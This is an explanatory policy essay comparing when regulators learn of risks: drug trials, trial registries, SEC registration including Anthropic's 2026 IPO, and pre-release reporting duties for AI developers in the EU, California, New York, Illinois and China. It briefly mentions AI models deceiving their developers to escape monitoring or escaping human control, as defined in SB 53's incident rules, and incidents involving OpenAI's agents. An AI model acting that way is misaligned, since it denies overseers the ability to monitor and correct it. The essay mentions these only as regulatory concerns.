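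The British medicines regulator had received the information it asked for, reviewed it and authorized the trial, but that information could not show what dose was safe. An expert group appointed by the government and led by Gordon Duff later concluded that the earlier studies had met the rules of the time but "did not predict a safe dose for use in humans", as Science|Business reported in *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* (2007).

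The men received about one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe when the developer, TeGenero, tested the drug on monkeys. But TGN1412 acted much more strongly on human immune cells. The monkeys had released small amounts of the same inflammatory chemicals that later overwhelmed the volunteers. *TGN1412*, a history of the case, says that this reaction should have prompted more caution and that TeGenero had done too few tests on human cells.

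Better tests might have led to a lower dose. The staff also gave all six men the drug so close together that they could not see how the first reacted before dosing the next. Waiting would have been a simpler precaution, and it could have spared the other five even without better tests.

The expert group made 22 recommendations. One was that staff in similar trials should give the first dose to a single person and wait long enough for a reaction to appear, according to Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The group also wanted companies to share more safety information and regulators to consult independent experts, PharmaTimes reported. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, published a guideline on first trials in people. For high-risk drugs, developers now often start from the lowest dose they expect to have any effect in humans,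 instead of working down from a dose that seemed harmless in animals. In the United States, the FDA gives dosing everyone at once as an example of a reason to put a trial on hold if the drug could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

The new guideline did not prevent another disaster in 2016, when a healthy volunteer in Rennes, France, died in the first human trial of BIA 10-2474. Five other men in his group received another dose the morning after he went into the hospital. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* reports that the agency then revised its guideline. Both cases show the limits of reviewing a drug's file before a trial. The Rennes case also shows that a trial needs a rule for stopping within hours, since even a safety report due within 7 days would have reached the regulator too late.

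### Two deadlines for public registration

The FDA keeps INDs confidential, so they don't inform the public. The public can remain uninformed even after the agency has seen a drug's results. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with what medical journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It judged the other 36 failed or doubtful. Of these, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the results look positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that nearly all the trials had succeeded, when the FDA knew that about half had not clearly done so.

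Registration is supposed to close this gap, but it has two different deadlines. A 2007 federal law and a later rule require sponsors to register a trial no later than 21 days after the first participant enrolls, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026). Since July 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, have refused to publish new trials unless the researchers registered them before enrolling anyone.

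| Duty | Deadline | What it mainly prevents | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND | 30 days before the first trial may begin | Unreasonable danger to participants | FDA hold |
| Registration under US law | 21 days after the first participant enrolls | A trial vanishing without a trace | Fines, loss of federal grants |
| Registration under journal policy | Before the first participant enrolls | Choosing the main outcome after seeing data | Refusal to publish |
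| Results under US law | Usually one year after the last main measurement | Burying an unwelcome result | Fines, loss of federal grants |

The legal deadline is enough to put a trial on the public record, so outsiders can ask about the results if they never appear. The journals' deadline is also meant to stop researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one will, and researchers who can choose their main outcome afterward could then report a success. If they had to name their main outcome before anyone enrolled, they could not switch it unnoticed.

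The extra 21 days make little difference in a trial that lasts for years, because it produces hardly any results in the first three weeks. In a short study of pain relief after surgery, the researchers could know by then how some patients had done.

US law doesn't require developers to register Phase 1 trials. A trial like the one at Northwick Park would therefore need an investigational new drug application (IND) in the United States, but not an entry in a public registry.

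The journals' threat not to publish unregistered trials worked quickly. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, found that the number of registered trials rose from 13,153 to 22,714 in those months, as the journals' policy took effect. But the threat gives a company no reason to disclose a trial it doesn't want to publish, so the legal duty is still necessary.

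### Does registration make results more honest?

The best-known evidence comes from heart disease trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and researchers in the later group had registered their main outcomes in advance.

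Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes may have contributed to the drop. Ordinary heart care improved, for instance, which left less for a new treatment to add. Kaplan and Irvin found that neither company funding nor the use of placebos explained the drop. The strongest support for their view is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterward, they could have presented about half of these trials as successes, which is close to the earlier rate.

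Registration has this effect only if someone compares the entry with the published article. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) checked 323 trials from leading journals a few years after the editors' policy began. Researchers had registered only 147 of them, fewer than half, before the trial ended and with a clear main outcome. Even among those 147, 46 (31%) showed signs that the main outcome in the article differed from the registered one, although the editors had access to the registry entries when they published the articles.

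### Late and missing results

Sponsors usually have a year after the last participant's main measurement to post results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed all 4,209 trials whose results fell due under the current rules between early 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors had posted results for 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 2,686 (63.8%) in total. They took a median of 424 days from that last measurement, 59 days over the limit, and compliance was not improving.

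Reporting may have improved a little since then. In an internal analysis, FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rules, compared with 36.2% in the earlier study. The two studies covered different trials, so some of the difference may come from how the researchers selected them.

The FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers who advise sponsors, disagree in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. In their experience, the usual causes are missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it is, and sometimes the sponsor has gone out of business. The 2020 study partly supports their explanation. The odds of reporting on time were about 12 times higher for sponsors with many trials than for those with few, and about 3 times higher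 for companies than for universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. Companies have the most to gain from hiding a bad result, but they also have staff who track deadlines. Deliberate concealment may still account for some of the missing results, and those could be the ones that matter most to patients.

### A penalty that the FDA hardly uses

A sponsor that breaks the rules can face a fine of up to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation, and then up to $10,000 a day if it does not fix the problem. It can also lose federal grants, as McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* explains. But the daily fine starts only 30 days after the FDA sends a formal noncompliance letter. A sponsor that ignored the letter for a year could owe about $3.4 million. Without a letter, it would owe no daily fines, however late its results were. Under merger law,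 the daily penalty runs from the start of the violation, even if officials have not noticed it.

The FDA rarely sends these formal letters. It first sends a preliminary letter asking the sponsor to comply. Wicks and Clissold count 232 preliminary letters from 2013 to April 2026. Only eight formal letters had followed, the first in April 2021. A July 2026 copy of the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists all eight and no fines. Six of the cases also have a response letter, dated 108 to 304 days after the formal letter, so they stayed open well past the 30-day limit without a fine.

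Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-led campaign group, petitioned the FDA to send more letters and impose fines where appropriate. FDA (2024) granted the petition in part. According to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary letters but would not commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement.

The FDA became more active in 2026. On March 30 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, covering over 3,000 trials with apparently missing or unfinished results. In October it sent formal letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*). It has now sent at least ten such letters in five and a half years, or about two a year, so a sponsor with overdue results is still very unlikely to get one.

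European sponsors also often post results late. Pkhakadze (2026), in *Key Finding*, reports that they post only 48% within the legal time limit and that the European Medicines Agency is introducing new enforcement measures.

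## How do securities rules time disclosure?

The federal Securities Act of 1933, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees, forbids a company from selling shares to the American public until its disclosures take effect. The company therefore has a stronger reason to disclose on time than a drug company, which can post its trial results late and carry on with its business.

The SEC checks whether a company has told investors what they need to know. It does not judge whether the shares are a good buy or whether the company's products are safe. In a 1957 speech, an SEC official said that it made no difference to the agency whether a security was "speculative or gilt-edged", and that the public had trouble understanding this. An AI developer that accurately described a dangerous model to investors would meet its duty under these rules.

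### The 20-day clock

The main disclosure document is the registration statement. It covers the company's business, finances, management and risks, and most of it goes into the prospectus that investors receive. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires the company's top executive, its finance and accounting chiefs and a majority of its board to sign the statement, so they can't easily claim later that it was someone else's work.

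A company generally may not offer shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement, and it may not sell them until the statement takes effect. By law, the statement takes effect on the 20th day after filing unless the SEC sets an earlier date. On paper, this is tacit clearance with a shorter wait than the 30 days for mergers and drug trials.

If a registration statement is plainly incomplete or inaccurate, the SEC can give notice within ten days of the filing, hold a hearing and refuse to let the statement take effect until the company fixes it. If the SEC finds at any time, even after sales have begun, that the statement is false or misleading, it can issue a stop order that suspends the registration. The U.S. Code lets officials demand the company's books and question people under oath when deciding whether to issue a stop order.

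### Why companies stop the clock

Almost no company relies on the 20-day period. Companies instead put a standard paragraph, known as a delaying amendment, on the cover of the registration statement. It postpones the effective date until the SEC declares the statement effective or the company chooses to start the 20-day period. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has this paragraph on its cover. Form S-1 is the usual registration form for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

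Companies give up the deadline partly so they can set the price on the day the statement takes effect, when they know what investors will pay. A date fixed 20 days ahead may fall in a bad week. Any amendment restarts the 20 days unless the SEC consents to it, and most companies amend their statements several times. Mistakes are also expensive, so a company would rather have the SEC's staff find them before it sells anything.

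SEC staff send their questions in a comment letter, and the company replies with answers and a revised draft. As a rule of thumb, the first letter takes about four weeks and each later one about two. If there are three letters and the company spends two weeks on each of its first two replies, the third letter arrives after about 12 weeks. The SEC rarely needs to issue a formal refusal order, because a company that wants to choose its effective date needs the staff's cooperation.

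The statutory deadline still matters when the regulator is unavailable. During the US government shutdown in the fall of 2025, most SEC staff could not work, and some companies left out the delaying amendment so that their registrations would take effect automatically after 20 days. Navan, which sells business travel software, went public that way in October.

### Private drafts and Anthropic's offering

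Since July 2017, any company planning an IPO has been able to start this exchange by submitting a confidential draft of its registration statement, under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). The draft can go through several rounds of comments before the public sees it, as A&O Shearman's *SEC Expands Confidential Review of Registration Statements* explains. The company must then publish the statement and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its roadshow, the meetings where executives pitch the shares to large investors.

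Anthropic's IPO followed this path. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft. The company said this gave it "the option to go public". If it had dropped the plan, its rivals would never have seen its accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the draft |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Anthropic submits a confidential draft | 0 |
| October 26 | Anthropic files publicly | 147 |
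| November 2 | Anthropic files its first public amendment | 154 |
| November 10 | The roadshow begins | 162 |
| November 18 | The SEC declares the statement effective and Anthropic sets the price | 170 |
| November 19 | Trading begins | 171 |
| November 20 | The sale closes | 172 |

The SEC had the documents for 170 days, and the public had them for 23. Anthropic began its roadshow 15 days after its public filing, the earliest date the policy allows. Without the delaying amendment, the October 26 filing would have taken effect on November 15, but the November 2 amendment would have moved that date to November 22 unless the SEC had consented to it.

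The price also shows why companies want to control the date. On November 10 Anthropic expected to charge between $70 and $78 a share. Eight days later it charged $83 and sold more shares than it had planned. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, not counting extra shares that the underwriters, the banks selling the offering, bought under an option.

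The SEC staff also publish their comment letters and the company's replies, but no earlier than 20 business days after the effective date, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest, about a month after investors bought the shares. The delay keeps the correspondence candid, and publication lets outsiders check whether the reviewers asked good questions.

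### Shelf registration for repeat sales

A large company may sell shares or bonds several times a year, and a full review each time would mostly cover the same facts. Shelf registration avoids this by letting the company file one registration statement for sales it may make over the next three years. When it wants to sell, it files a short supplement with the amount, price and terms. Investors get everything else from the original filing and from the company's regular reports, which automatically become part of that filing.

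Suppose a company registers with the SEC in January and sells $2 billion of bonds in March. It can agree on a price with investors and file the prospectus supplement within two business days of doing so. The SEC doesn't normally review the supplement before the sale.

Companies have to qualify for this treatment. The short registration form, Form S-3, is open to companies that have been filing reports for at least 12 months and, for most shelf sales, have at least $75 million of shares in public hands, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Capital Markets Framework*. A company that files its regular reports late can lose access to the form for a year, which gives it a reason to file on time even without fines. The biggest companies, with at least $700 million of shares in public hands or $1 billion of registered debt, get automatic shelf registration, according to Mondaq's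 *SEC Proposes Sweeping Registered Offering Reform and Filer Status Simplification*. Their registration statements take effect as soon as they file them.

On May 19, 2026, the SEC proposed dropping both the 12-month wait and the $75 million minimum, so companies could use the short form immediately after an IPO, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Cleary Discusses SEC’s Proposed Registered Offering Reform* (2026). The change would spare Anthropic a wait of about a year, but companies would no longer have to build a record of reliable reporting before using the form.

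AI developers face a similar problem of repetition. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the dots agents and GPT-6.2 Astra within 75 days. Three full filings would have repeated a lot of material. With a standing file, OpenAI could have sent the overseer a short-form notice of what had changed with each update.

A supplement can safely be short because a company's new shares usually carry the same rights as its old ones. A new version of a model, however, may have capabilities that its predecessor lacked, and the developer may not know what they are until it has tested the model. A short notice for a new version is therefore safe only if someone has checked that the standing file still describes the model.

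### What counts as material

Most securities disclosure duties cover only "material" information, because requiring companies to disclose everything would be unworkable. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court said that companies should weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its size.

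An AI developer worth $100 billion might run tests that suggest a 10% chance that it will have to withdraw its main product, which would cut the company's value by $30 billion. The expected loss would be $3 billion, or 3% of the company's value. There is no official cutoff, but a reasonable investor would very probably want to know about the risk.

Now suppose the developer finds that a few users could get its model to help them make a poison. A fix would cost $5 million, and the company estimates a 10% chance of paying $200 million in damages. Its expected cost is $25 million, or 0.025% of its value. The company's lawyers could reasonably call the flaw immaterial unless the news would also drive away customers or bring in regulators. But a public-safety overseer would care far more about the poison than about the withdrawn product.

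Materiality therefore depends on danger to investors' money, and it covers danger to other people only when the company is likely to pay for it. This affects what companies disclose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the filing only briefly mentions existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to seem like a normal company. He also found most of the document repetitive boilerplate. A company that fears being sued over an omission has good reason to list every conceivable risk, which can make the important ones hard to find.

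### Four business days for major events

Once a company is public, it files annual and quarterly reports, and it reports certain major events in between on Form 8-K. Such events include signing or ending a major contract, replacing the auditor, losing the chief executive and entering bankruptcy. The usual deadline is four business days after the event, so Form 8-K reporting is closer to incident reporting than to advance notice.

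Since 2023 the form has also covered material cyberattacks. For these, the four business days instead begin when the company determines that the attack is material, according to *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update*. It must then describe the attack's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company.

If a company discovers a break-in on a Monday and concludes on Thursday of the following week that the damage is material, its report is due the next Wednesday, 16 days after the discovery. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in making that decision, but companies still have some control over when the reporting period begins. A drug company has less control, because its seven days for reporting a death run from when it first receives the information.

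The US Attorney General can postpone the report if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120. The company cannot grant itself this delay, even if it thinks the information is highly sensitive.

In April 2026, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to abolish the cyberattack disclosure item or narrow it considerably (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). One problem with the rule is that attackers also read public filings, possibly while the victim is still repairing its systems. They can also use the rule to threaten victims. In November 2023, shortly before companies had to comply, a ransomware gang complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the gang's attack. Reporting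 attacks confidentially to an overseer would avoid much of this problem, but it would leave investors uninformed.

### Why false statements are costly

Investors who buy shares under a registration statement can sue if it contained a false statement of a material fact or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that the company lied on purpose. According to CertFuel, an exam preparation site, directors, underwriters and others can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company doesn't have that defense. Lawyers call this near-strict liability, since the company can still win if the buyer knew the truth, and it owes less if the share price fell for other reasons.

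Damages under this rule cannot exceed the offering price. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares in its offering, including the extra ones, at $83 each, so the theoretical maximum is about $93.5 billion. If a false statement in an offering of that size caused the shares to fall by $20, buyers could claim up to $22.5 billion. Daily fines for breaking the merger notice rules would take more than a thousand years to reach that amount.

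Other statements, such as those in press releases and 8-K reports, fall under the general ban on securities fraud. Investors suing under that ban have a harder task, since they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their losses. Congress has also protected many forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not forecasts made in an IPO.

The SEC can bring its own cases, seek fines and ask a court to bar people from running public companies. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate fraud. Even if neither agency has time to pursue a case, thousands of investors can join a single class action. Their lawyers usually take a share of any recovery, so private law firms look for false statements at their own expense, while nobody has a comparable financial reason to look for missing clinical trial results.

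Private suits work under securities rules because investors have a measurable loss and a clear right to sue over it. Someone injured by a company's product has no such loss or right unless they also own its shares, and would have to sue under other laws.

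## Which laws already require AI developers to report before release?

The European Union, China and three American states have laws that require AI developers to report on their models. Only China makes companies wait for official clearance before a public launch. The EU often gets its first notice months before release, but that notice contains little about what the model can do, and the full safety report isn't due until release day. California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to publish a report by the time they release a model. Neither the EU nor the states impose a waiting period like the 30-day one for mergers and drug trials.

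### The EU's two-week notice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough that a failure or misuse could do widespread harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. Critics doubt that computing power is still a good guide to danger, but developers can forecast how much they will use.

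The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers usually learn this before the model meets the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces, they can know before training ends because training a large model takes a lot of planning and companies reserve the computing power in advance. A developer that plans a large run in January may therefore owe a notice in January, even if it won't release the model until summer.

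The wording leaves some room for delay, because a company that keeps its training plan vague can argue that it did not yet know how much computing power it would use. American companies have similar leeway over when to report cyberattacks to investors.

The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold. The Act doesn't require test results at this stage, and none exist before training. With the notice, the developer can include arguments that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the extra duties apply.

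The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk group on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, so a company can't avoid the duties by failing to notify. The developer of a model added this way must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the group.

This procedure does not stop the developer from training or releasing the model while the Commission reads the notice. Officials learn from the notice that a model is coming, and must ask for any other information they want.

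### What goes into the Model Report

Most of the detail comes later, under a code of practice that spells out how developers can meet the Act's requirements. Following the code is voluntary, and a company may show that it complies in some other way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks for two main documents. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

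In its Safety and Security Framework, the company describes its general method, including which levels of risk it will accept, what safeguards it will add at each level, and when it expects to build a model that passes the highest level its models have reached so far. That forecast could give officials warning of a dangerous capability before any model has it.

The Model Report covers a particular model. It includes:

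- how the developer built the model, what it can do and how people are expected to use it;
- why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that judgment wrong;
- all test results that bear on the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test;
- the safeguards, their known limits, and any available reports from outside testers;
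- plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ.

The random samples let officials check a small part of the evidence themselves. For example, a developer may report that its model failed a test on biological weapons, but the samples may show that the model refused to answer, and a refusal is weak evidence of what the model can do. The EU AI Office can ask for more samples. It also receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

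The developer must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the EU market. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can come up to 15 business days later, provided that the developer supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk picture, but it doesn't have to include the test results. Officials could therefore wait until three weeks after release to see the evidence for the developer's conclusion.

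Developers must update the report when something seriously undermines their case that the model is safe enough. The code's examples include new tools, further training, a serious incident and a major change in how people use the model. The dots agents that OpenAI added to Astra look like such a change. Developers must also send the AI Office an update on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model is as safe as one they have already assessed.

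### One model's deadlines in Europe

Suppose a developer following the code approves a training plan above the threshold on January 11, 2027, and releases the model in the EU on June 1. On September 1 it gives the model new tools that require an updated report, and it finished that report on August 31. If the developer uses all the time allowed, the documents are due as follows.

| Date in 2027 | What is due | Timing relative to release |
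|---|---|---|
| January 25 | Threshold notice to the Commission | 127 days before |
| February 22 | Company confirms its Framework, four weeks after the notice | 99 days before |
| March 1 | AI Office gets the Framework, five business days later | 92 days before |
| June 1 | Model Report, or an interim version | Same day |
| June 22 | Full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts a delay | 21 days after |
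| August 31 | Company finishes the update on the new tools | 91 days after |
| September 7 | AI Office gets the update | 98 days after |

By release day, the AI Office would have known about the model for four months and about the company's methods for three, but it might not see the model's test results until that day. For the September change, the developer must finish its assessment before users get the new tools, but the office might not receive that assessment until six days after the tools' release.

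The Commission can also receive the Framework much later than in this example. A developer must confirm the Framework at least two weeks before release and then has five business days to share it. If the developer notified the Commission only a month before release, the Commission might not receive the Framework until a week before release.

These dates depend on the European launch. A developer that released the model in the United States on May 1 and in the EU on June 1 would still have to report to the AI Office on June 1. Officials could learn from a month of American use, but they could not object before anyone used the model.

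### The Commission's powers so far

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

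Stan also reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It can also restrict a model's availability, which would work like a hold. But officials have to start the process themselves, and the developer may release the model on schedule even if they haven't finished. The early threshold notice is therefore more useful than its thin contents suggest. Officials who know in January that a model is coming can request information in March and try to get access in April.

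The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two lines of inquiry, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine.

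On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman for the Commission said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

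Some European politicians want the AI Office to do more. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

### California's report on release day

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models, and asked a group of experts for a new plan. The resulting bill, SB 53, is less strict, and a California State Assembly analysis describes it as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

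SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold. The count includes later training, so a developer can bring an older model under the law by training it further. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text.

Any developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" releasing it. A smaller company need only give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside testers. They can put all this in a system card, as OpenAI did for Astra on launch day.

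Here "catastrophic" means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks with little supervision, or escapes human control. A model that makes smaller frauds easier would fall outside the definition, even if many people lost money.

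The report is due when the developer makes the model available to others for use. Access for selected partners usually counts, but access mainly for testing does not. The testing exception lets outside testers start work before the developer has written its report. It also gives companies a reason to call an early release an evaluation.

SB 53 also requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model. It leaves the meaning of that phrase partly to the companies, since each large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to report it.

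Developers can redact a published report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state doesn't automatically receive that version. False statements about catastrophic risk are illegal, but a developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable. A company that sells shares to the public has no such defense for a false statement in its registration documents.

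### Internal use and incidents in California

SB 53 gives the state some information that the public doesn't get. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The California Department of Technology directs companies to file these summaries with the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.

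A developer can move a model from internal use to release between two summaries. If a developer filed one summary on March 31, gave its staff a new model on April 12 and released it on June 1, the next summary would be due on June 30. The state might not read about the risks of internal use until 29 days after the public got the model.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the narrow definition, theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On the known facts, the Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't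 qualify, although an overseer would want to hear about such an event before the next release.

Employees may be California's best source of early warning. SB 53 protects staff who work on safety risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to public safety, even before a release. But these reports are voluntary, so the state can't plan its reviews around them.

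SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that failed to publish its report would break the law but face no fine under SB 53.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the general approach. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later while relying on the companies' expertise in the meantime. That is a good reason to require reports, but not to wait until release day for them. A report filed 30 days earlier would supply the same evidence and leave time to question it before release.

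### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, including the 10^26-operation threshold, the $500 million revenue threshold and the requirement to report by release. They also set shorter deadlines for reporting incidents and larger fines for repeat violations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
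| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Report on each model | Public, by release | Public, by release | Public, by release |
| Internal-risk summaries | Every three months, or as the developer chooses | Every three months, or as the office agrees | Every three months, or as the agency agrees |
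| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Filing about the company | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. A company therefore can't put off the deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion.

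The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts but nothing about any model, so a developer can file it once and release several models before it has to renew. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

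New York's new office can make rules to carry out the law and consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It might use this power to require reports some days before release, though a developer could argue in court that the legislature deliberately chose release day as the deadline.

Illinois has the most demanding of the three laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and no other American jurisdiction requires outside safety audits of AI developers, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the audits and safety frameworks become mandatory on January 1, 2028.

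The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer complied with the law, including whether it followed its own safety framework. The report also covers how good the developer's internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

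The audit partly fixes the weakness of self-reporting. If a company published a misleading summary of its risk tests, the auditor could compare it with the originals, which officials in California may never see. But an annual audit isn't tied to any release, so a company audited in January that released a model in March might not get the auditor's view of that release until the following year. The auditor also checks whether the company followed the rules, so a company that fully follows a weak framework could still pass.

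Other states may pass similar laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. However, a federal discussion draft would suspend state laws on AI model development for three years if Congress enacted it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that this would affect laws like these three the most.

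### China's clearance before launch

*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) dates China's rules on AI-generated deepfakes to November 2022. Rules on generative AI services followed in August 2023. The generative AI rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and the duty to report covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. There is no computing threshold, so even a small company's chatbot can need clearance, and a very powerful model doesn't need it if the model stays inside a laboratory.

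The company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The assessment focuses on what the service might say, including political content that the government forbids, so a model could pass and still be able to help a skilled hacker. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 95% on questions the model should refuse.

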